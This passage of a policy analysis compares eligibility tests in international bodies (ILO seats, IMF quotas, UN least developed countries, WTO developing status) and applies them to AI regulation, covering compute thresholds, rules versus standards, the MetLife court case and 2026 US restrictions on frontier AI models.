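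The definitions mattered as much as the weights. India claimed 20 million industrial workers, but the ILO counted 8 million because it excluded artisans and most farm workers. India later claimed 12 million industrial workers and 25.8 million agricultural ones. Its case became stronger in August 1922, when the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that the ILO could regulate agricultural labour. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini had meanwhile drafted eight new criteria, including migration and foreign trade. The ILO's committee thought them better than the old ones but dropped them because members could not supply the data.

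The Council of the League of Nations, whose decision was final, gave Denmark's and Switzerland's seats to India and Canada in September 1922. The French representative conceded that an ordinary person would consider India a greater industrial state than Sweden. The Council acknowledged in its report that it had weighed political considerations alongside the statistics. The British Empire now had three of the eight seats, as the New Zealand Herald's *The League of Nations* (1922) noted. An ILO commission then proposed reserving only six seats, because members agreed on the top six states and argued only about the last two. The ILO's members voted 62 to 8 to keep all eight.

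The indicators had thus settled most of the seats, and the dispute was among states near the cutoff. In 1983 the ILO replaced the indicators with a single measure, GDP at market exchange rates, which favours large economies over small, highly industrialised ones. Article 7 of the ILO's *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* now reserves ten of the 28 government seats for the members of chief industrial importance. ITCILO, the ILO's training centre, lists Brazil and China among the holders.

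The Inquirer's *Bello wants more countries to have voting, speaking rights in ILO* describes a 1986 amendment that would abolish the reserved seats but cannot take effect until at least five of the ten states holding them ratify it. Meanwhile, the Governing Body decided in early 2026 to reconsider which ten states should hold the seats and scheduled that decision for November, according to the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026). The Governing Body also asked for a proposal to appoint a committee of experts, as in 1919.

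### The IMF's formula

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives every member a quota instead of dividing members into two groups. The quota sets how much money a member must provide, largely determines its votes, and affects how much it can borrow.

The IMF uses a weighted formula to guide these quotas. GDP counts for 50%, openness for 30%, economic variability for 15% and international reserves for 5%. Openness is the total of a country's payments to and receipts from the rest of the world, and variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate. The GDP figure is itself a blend, as the IMF explains, of GDP at market exchange rates and GDP adjusted for local prices, with weights of 60% and 40%. If *Y*, *O*, *V* and *R* are a country's shares of the four world totals, its calculated share is proportional to

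(0.50*Y* + 0.30*O* + 0.15*V* + 0.05*R*)^0.95

The exponent, called the "compression factor", narrows the gap between large and small members. A member with 100 times another's weighted share has a quota only 79 times as large.

Suppose a country has 9% of world GDP at market rates and 11.5% after adjusting for price differences. Its blended GDP share is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 11.5 = 10%. If it also has 6% of openness, 8% of variability and 12% of reserves, its weighted share is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.05 × 12 = 8.6%. Raising that to the power 0.95 gives 9.7%. After this step, all members' shares add up to more than 100%, so the IMF scales them down. If they add up to 118%, the country's calculated share is 8.2%. A small country with a weighted share of 0.1% would have a calculated share of 0.12%.

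Members negotiate the actual quotas, which can differ from the formula's results. The IMF calls the gap between calculated and actual shares "out-of-lineness" (Boston University, 2025). The gap is especially large for China. The country has more than 16% of world GDP but only about 6% of IMF quotas, according to figures from the economist Mark Sobel cited in Traders Union's *Quota agreement limits China to 6 percent IMF share despite stronger GDP*. At the World Bank, China's share is less than half of what the Bank's own formula suggests, according to The Standard's *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply* (2026). American and other Western officials have slowed changes at both institutions, arguing that members have not reached a consensus and that China lacks transparency.

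Changes to IMF quotas need 85% of the votes, and the United States has more than 16%, so it can block them alone. The most recent agreement, from 2023, would raise every member's quota by 50%, leaving their shares unchanged. Even this increase has been slow to take effect. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) gave members more time to approve it. In September 2026 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes China and India, were still calling for the increase, according to the National Herald's *BRICS calls for IMF, World Bank reforms, hits unilateral tariffs and sanctions*.

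The calculated shares keep changing. An annual update published in 2015 raised the share of emerging and developing countries by 1.3 percentage points to 48.7%, according to the IMF. The IMF (2025) has since updated the data through 2023. The formula therefore shows how outdated the quotas are, but it does not require the members who benefit from them to give anything up.

### Different rules for entry and exit

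The United Nations keeps a list of least developed countries, which get easier access to export markets and some extra aid. A committee of independent experts reviews the list every three years. The committee considers income per head, a human assets index covering health and education, and an index of vulnerability to economic and environmental shocks. In the 2024 review, the cutoffs for joining the list differed from those for leaving it.

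| Criterion | To join | To leave |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income per head | $1,088 or less | $1,306 or more |
| Human assets index (higher is better) | 60 or less | 66 or more |
| Vulnerability index (lower is better) | 36 or more | 32 or less |
| Criteria a country must meet | All three | Any two, at two reviews in a row |

A country can also qualify to leave if its income is far above the usual cutoff, whatever its other scores. To join, it must have no more than 75 million people and must agree to be listed.

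The gap between the cutoffs prevents flicker, in which an actor near a line keeps changing status because of small changes in its figures. Suppose income were the only criterion and a country's income per head was $1,050 at one review, $1,150 at the next and $1,050 at the third. With a single cutoff of $1,088, the country would leave the list and rejoin it three years later. Its exporters would lose their tariff advantages and then regain them, and foreign buyers could not rely on its prices. With separate cutoffs, the country would stay on the list until its income reached $1,306.

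Requiring a country to appear ready to leave the list at two reviews in a row guards against a single unusual year. If a country that should stay on the list has a 30% chance of appearing ready to leave at any one review, the chance of this happening twice in a row is 9%, provided the errors are independent. The drawback is that a country that really has developed keeps its benefits for at least three more years.

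The gap also means that two countries with identical figures can have different statuses. A country with an income of $1,200, a human assets score of 63 and a vulnerability score of 34 meets none of the cutoffs for joining or leaving the list, so it keeps its current status. This difference in treatment is easier to justify for a status that countries plan around for years than for a duty that is simple to start or stop.

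The exit rule also produces errors. Equatorial Guinea left the list in 2017 because oil had raised its average income, although its human assets score was still too low. Vanuatu left in 2020 because its income and human assets were high enough, although it was still highly vulnerable. The UN had delayed its departure after a cyclone devastated the islands in 2015.

### Countries that classify themselves

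At the World Trade Organization (WTO), members decide for themselves whether they are developing countries. The status entitles them to special and differential treatment, such as more time to carry out agreements. Other members can challenge a country's use of these provisions, but the WTO has no general test for which countries qualify. Singapore and South Korea claimed the status long after they had become rich.

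In 2019 the United States proposed an OR test to end this in current and future negotiations. A member would lose the special treatment if it met any one of four criteria:

- it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, or had begun the process of joining;
- it belonged to the G20, a group of large economies;
- the World Bank classed it as a high-income country;
- it accounted for at least 0.5% of world trade in goods.

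The test would have covered Singapore, but also India, a G20 member whose output per head was then only about $2,000 a year. Vietnam would have lost the treatment because of its trade alone. The proposal reopened the ILO dispute about totals and ratios, this time with India on the other side. In 1922 India had argued that the size of its economy mattered more than its level of development, but in 2019 it joined China in a paper that emphasised how far both lagged behind rich countries in income per head.

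The WTO makes such decisions by consensus, so any country that stood to lose its status could block the proposal, and members did not adopt it. But Brazil, Singapore and South Korea each said in 2019 that they would not claim special treatment in future negotiations. Brazil did so in return for American support for its bid to join the OECD. In September 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, announced that China would not seek new special treatment in current or future negotiations. China still calls itself a developing country and keeps the treatment it has under existing agreements. It probably would not have made this concession if doing so had required a formal reclassification.

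Gidney expects any statistical test of development to provoke the same arguments over the choice of indicators as the ILO's did. That is plausible, but self-declaration also provokes arguments, about whether each country's claim is honest.

### States that want in and states that want out

A state that wants to avoid a duty tries to make its figures look small, as a company does, but a state that wants a seat exaggerates them. An AND test for a seat is therefore the hardest to game, because the state must meet every criterion, and an OR test is the easiest, because it must meet only one.

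Some countries refuse a status that would bring them benefits. Ghana, Papua New Guinea and Zimbabwe have each met the criteria for the least developed countries but declined to join the list. Other governments have asked the UN for more time before leaving it.

States have less reason to exaggerate their importance when a privilege also brings a financial burden. An IMF member that wants more votes must also accept a larger financial commitment. India used this link in its dispute with the ILO. The League counted India among its largest members when setting contributions, and India threatened to pay less if it was not considered important enough for a seat. The scale that the New Zealand Herald reported in 1922 assigned India 65 of the League's 944 units and Britain 95.

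States can influence the test much more directly than most companies can, because the states being assessed also write the rules. Each government knows its own figures, so when governments argue about weights, they are largely arguing about who qualifies. Poland, which had little access to the sea, wanted the ILO to drop the merchant fleet from its indicators. Switzerland argued that advanced development and a long record in labour law should count for more than total output.

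The IMF's members have similar interests. Adjusting GDP for local prices helps poorer countries, where a given income buys more. The openness measure helps countries that trade a lot for their size, partly because it counts gross trade flows. A country that imports $90 of parts, assembles a phone and exports it for $100 adds $10 to its GDP but $190 to its openness.

The 2015 update simulated formulas without variability, reassigning its 15% weight in several ways. For the country with a weighted share of 8.6%, moving that weight to GDP would raise the share to 8.9%, while moving it to openness would reduce it to 8.3%. IMF staff also tested exponents of 0.925 and 0.975. If one member's weighted share is 100 times another's, its quota would be 71 times as large under the lower exponent and 89 times as large under the higher one, compared with 79 times now. All these versions are defensible,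 so choosing between them takes more than statistical expertise.

### Who would belong to an AI agreement

Proposals for an international agreement on AI often take nuclear bodies as their model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Governments would regulate the largest training runs at home, and the agency would certify that their rules met a common standard. A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar states whose rules had not been certified from importing advanced AI chips.

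Belfield calls this agreement a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI. It resembles the treaty's Article III, under which members may supply nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states only if the material is subject to inspection. The treaty's 1967 date permanently divides states by what they had already done, whereas certification would let any state qualify by changing how it regulates AI, and a state could later lose its certificate. Certification also creates a better incentive, because a government that wants chips has to adopt the safety rules the agreement is meant to spread.

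The proposal combines two kinds of test. A single compute threshold, which Belfield puts at 10^26 FLOP and expects to rise, would determine which training runs need extra scrutiny. To decide whether a state qualified for membership, the agency would judge its whole regulatory system. A government could game that judgement by passing the required law and not enforcing it, so Belfield wants the agency to audit and inspect data centres as well as read the rules.

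Recognition would matter most at the start. Belfield suggests that the agency could grow out of the international network of AI safety institutes. He lists the institutes of Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany and Italy, together with the EU's AI Office. These governments would probably write the standard that later applicants had to meet, as the existing powers do in Bull's club. China is not on the list, though Belfield notes that it had committed to creating an institute. He also proposes a separate joint project to train frontier models, which is explicitly for the United States and its allies and leaves agreements with adversaries to its last phase.

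All of this depends on advanced chips being scarce and necessary. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export rules has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But a state that makes its own advanced chips, or already has enough of them, would lose little by staying outside. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for compute. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP suggests this has begun to happen.

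An agreement based on certification would also need a rule for when a state loses its certificate. If one failed inspection cut off a state's chip imports, a minor or disputed breach could disrupt its whole AI industry. Requiring two failed inspections in a row would prevent this, much as the UN requires two consecutive reviews before a country leaves its list of least developed countries. But if inspections were a year apart, a state that had stopped complying could import chips for another year after its first failure, and it would still have those chips after losing its certificate.

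## Discretion, court review and revision of the test

An agency that certified states' AI rules would have to decide how much of its test to specify before any state applied. National regulators face the same choice when they designate companies. Legal scholars call a test a rule if the lawmaker fixes its content in advance, and a standard if an official or judge fixes its content while applying it. A cutoff of 10^26 FLOP is a rule, while a law covering any developer whose models pose "an unreasonable risk" is a standard.

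### Rules, standards and the number of cases

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that a rule usually costs more to create, because the lawmaker has to work out the right answer beforehand. A standard costs more to use, because each actor has to predict how an official will see its case, and the official then has to decide it. The argument for a rule is stronger the more often a law applies, because the lawmaker pays for a rule's content only once, while the extra costs of a standard recur with every case.

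Suppose a rule for AI costs $6 million to write and $50,000 each time it is applied, counting spending by both the developer and the authority. A standard, which leaves more to case-by-case judgement, costs $1 million to write and $550,000 each time. The totals are equal at ten cases. If the law designates companies and there are five leading developers, the rule costs $6.25 million and the standard $3.75 million. If it designates models and 15 qualify for a decision each year, the rule costs $6.75 million in the first year and the standard $9.25 million. The small number of leading developers therefore favours a standard mainly when the law designates companies.

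Fast technical change also favours judgement over rules. A rule that spared officials from reassessing the five companies every year would make up for the work of writing it after two years, but it would never do so if it had to be rewritten every year.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a law if they can cheaply find out how it applies to their plans. Leading AI companies can afford good lawyers, but even good lawyers cannot reliably predict what an official will decide before the official has formed a view. The decision may also come too late to work. Forrest observes that the government cannot always undo a release, particularly of an open-source model.

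Kaplow treats the choice between rules and standards as separate from the choice between simple and complex laws. The score for global banks, for example, is a complex rule with twelve indicators, and "unreasonable risk" is a standard with one criterion. Legislators can therefore use several criteria without giving officials discretion, if they also fix the cutoffs and say how to combine the criteria. People who complain that rules cover the wrong cases are often comparing a simple rule with a standard that lets officials consider everything. A more detailed rule would cover fewer of the wrong cases.

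### Lobbying over a case and lobbying over a number

Judging five companies costs far less than the decisions are worth to those companies. If designation costs a developer $50 million a year, spending $5 million to influence the decision makes sense even if it reduces the developer's chance of designation by only ten percentage points for one year.

Khan warns that an institution with discretion to adapt its own standards is constantly open to influence from whichever party knows the technology best. In AI, that is usually the developer. The developer also knows its own compliance costs and can exaggerate them when it asks for lighter treatment.

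Officials can also use discretion to reward friends and punish opponents. President Trump's AI executive order provides for officials to help choose who gets early access to models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who feared that officials could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

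Companies lobby over fixed numbers too, and the changes they win can last for years. For example, SB 53's opponents helped raise its revenue condition from $100 million to $500 million, which benefits every developer with revenue between those amounts until someone changes the law.

A numerical threshold normally offers some protection against favouritism because it applies to every firm. In an industry with thousands of firms, a legislator cannot easily exempt one without exempting many others. This protection is weaker when there are only five developers. If their yearly revenues are $0.3 billion, $2 billion, $8 billion, $20 billion and $50 billion, everyone involved knows that a cutoff of $2.5 billion exempts the first two. The threshold is still public, however, and a company that grows past it loses its exemption.

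To keep companies from capturing a regulator that can adapt its rules, Khan proposes public notice and comment, reasons for each change, and some distance between the regulator and the companies it regulates. A right to challenge individual designations in court can also make officials give reasons. The best-known American example concerns an insurance company.

### MetLife

The Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council and let it designate nonbank financial companies whose distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. The Act lists ten considerations, including a company's debts, its ties to other large firms and how closely other authorities already regulate it. The council may also consider any other risk-related factor, and no factor has a fixed weight.

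The council published guidance in 2012 on how it would use this power. It would first select companies that had at least $50 billion in assets and met at least one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. It would then make an overall assessment of each selected company under six headings: size, interconnectedness, substitutability, leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation.

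In December 2014, the council designated MetLife, the largest American life insurer, which had about $900 billion in assets. It reasoned that if MetLife got into trouble, its creditors and trading partners could lose money, and customers could demand their money back. MetLife might then have to sell assets quickly and push down their prices. The council's independent insurance expert voted against the designation, and MetLife sued.

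Judge Rosemary Collyer annulled the designation in March 2016, in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, for three reasons, none of which concerned the number of criteria. First, the council had departed from its guidance without acknowledging the change. The guidance described three of the six headings as ways to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case the council assumed distress and considered only what would follow. Second, the council had not properly estimated the resulting losses, although its guidance made significant damage to the wider economy a condition of designation. Third, it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer relied on a 2015 Supreme Court decision about the cost of environmental rules to hold that it had to do so.

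The government appealed, but under a new administration it dropped the appeal in January 2018, so no higher court ruled on Collyer's reasoning. By October 2018, the council had released the three other companies it had designated under this power. One of them, GE Capital, had got rid of more than half of its assets, a way of escaping designation that also reduces the danger a firm poses.

The council has since rewritten its guidance twice, and two administrations have drawn very different tests from the same list of considerations in the statute. In 2019 it dropped the numerical filter and said it would first try to deal with risky activities across the industry. It would designate a company only after assessing how likely it was to get into distress, and only if the expected benefits justified the costs. In November 2023 it removed the preference for dealing with activities first, the likelihood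 assessment and the cost-benefit comparison.

A similar ruling could cause more trouble for AI regulation because AI has no long record of failures. If a court required the regulator to estimate the probability that a developer's model would cause a catastrophe, few designations would survive. Legislators can prevent this by stating whether designation depends on likelihood or only on possible harm, and whether the regulator must consider costs to the company.

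Litigation is also slow. The MetLife decision came 15 months after the designation, by which time an AI developer could have replaced its model more than once. Fixed numbers leave less for a court to examine, although they do not prevent lawsuits, as the European cases about TikTok and Zalando show. MetLife won largely because the judge could compare the council's decision with the method it had published, which gives agencies a reason to publish less.

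### Restrictions without published criteria

The US government went much further in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without publishing any test that they had met. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June required a licence for foreign nationals to access the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds, a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a power to require licences for goods that might reach foreign military-intelligence users.

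Reuters and Bloomberg both saw copies of the letter. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report, says Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The reports are compatible if Lutnick used the law's wording to name a danger but gave no evidence that these models posed it.

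In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. A senior official gave another explanation, blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

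These explanations point to three target properties: what foreign militaries could do with a model, how well its safeguards work, and how responsibly its developer behaves. Another developer could not have used them to judge whether its own model was at risk of a similar order.

The White House soon asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, Gold (2026) reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. A source said that OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI agreed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. In TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, Altman supports extensive safety testing but objects to "the government picking the customers". The other company had received a binding order from the Commerce Department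 rather than a request, although officials seem to have considered the two companies' models equally capable.

The government exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction on 26 June. It withdrew the licence requirement for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the withdrawal followed a Commerce Department review of the security concerns.

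These events largely confirm ARI's August claim that the administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. No public criteria explained either restriction. But "regularly preventing" is less exact, because Anthropic had already released its models and OpenAI could begin its release with selected customers.

Officials had some reason to act without a published test. The executive order's benchmarks did not exist yet, and a weakness discovered three days after a release may not fit any criterion written beforehand. But their legal authority was doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that three earlier Commerce Department opinions had said remote access to software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to extend controls to remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The government's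 withdrawal of the directive made a ruling on its legal authority less likely, whereas MetLife had obtained a ruling in its own case.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but argues that the government can publish its thresholds while keeping its assessment methods secret. Export rules have long listed the key lengths and processor speeds that trigger controls on encryption and hardware, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. De Mooy wants the same for AI, along with written reasons, an appeal to another authority and a deadline after which a developer may release its model. Mayer Brown similarly suggests that the Commerce Department could use a temporary category in the export rules to publish the technical parameters that concern it.

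ARI would keep an emergency power for dangers that no published standard anticipates. An order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the order of 12 June would have lapsed on 15 June unless officials had gone to court. Officials could still act quickly, but a mistaken order could disrupt customers for several days.

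### Four ways to revise a test

A published cutoff needs a procedure for revising it, especially if it depends on training compute. The main options differ in who makes the decision.

| Procedure | Who decides | How fast | Actors already designated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act (EU) | The European Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | Preparation, then three to six months for objections | Article 51 gives no transitional rule |
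| Yearly review (California) | A state department recommends and the legislature decides | Often a year or more after the recommendation | Keep their duties until a new law takes effect |
| Fixed review cycle (ARI's proposal) | The regulator | The length of the cycle, plus time to make the rule | The new rule would have to settle this |
| Automatic indexing | Nobody, once the formula is law | On a set date | Enter or leave automatically, unless the law protects them |

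Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, taking account of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The article leaves the direction open. More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, but the Commission could also raise it as the most advanced models improve, because high-impact capabilities are relative to those models. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, after legislators had amended other parts of the Act.

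California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, beginning by 1 January 2027. The compute cutoff is still 10^26 operations. If the legislature adopted a recommendation during 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. New York changed its size criterion in 2026 but kept the same compute cutoff.

ARI would shorten the process by letting the regulator itself change the compute threshold after each scheduled review, and later replace it with a definition based on capabilities. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of progress, a cutoff that was right at one review is 36 times too high two years later. Shorter review cycles keep the test more accurate but give companies more chances to lobby.

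Officials have revised other figures quickly when they did not need a new law. The Commerce Department replaced its first test for AI chips after a year, but Congress took eight years to raise the $50 billion cutoff for banks.

Automatic indexing avoids the delay and the repeated lobbying, but it needs a reliable statistic. Governments publish inflation and GDP figures, which work for cutoffs in dollars. No official statistic measures the efficiency of AI training, and errors in an estimate compound every year. Suppose a law divides a cutoff of 10^26 by six every year, so that after three years the cutoff is about 4.6 × 10^23. If efficiency actually improved only threefold a year, the cutoff should be about 3.7 × 10^24. The law's cutoff would be eight times too low and would cover many harmless models.

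Raising a cutoff releases some actors already designated, perhaps including one that is still dangerous, while lowering it can impose duties on a company for something it did years earlier. SB 53 covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. If legislators lowered its cutoff to 10^25 FLOP without a transitional rule, a company that trained one model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would become a frontier developer even if it had since stopped training models. It could still report incidents, but it would be too late to take precautions during training. Legislators could apply duties about training and release only to later models, and give newly designated companies a few months to prepare for the other duties.
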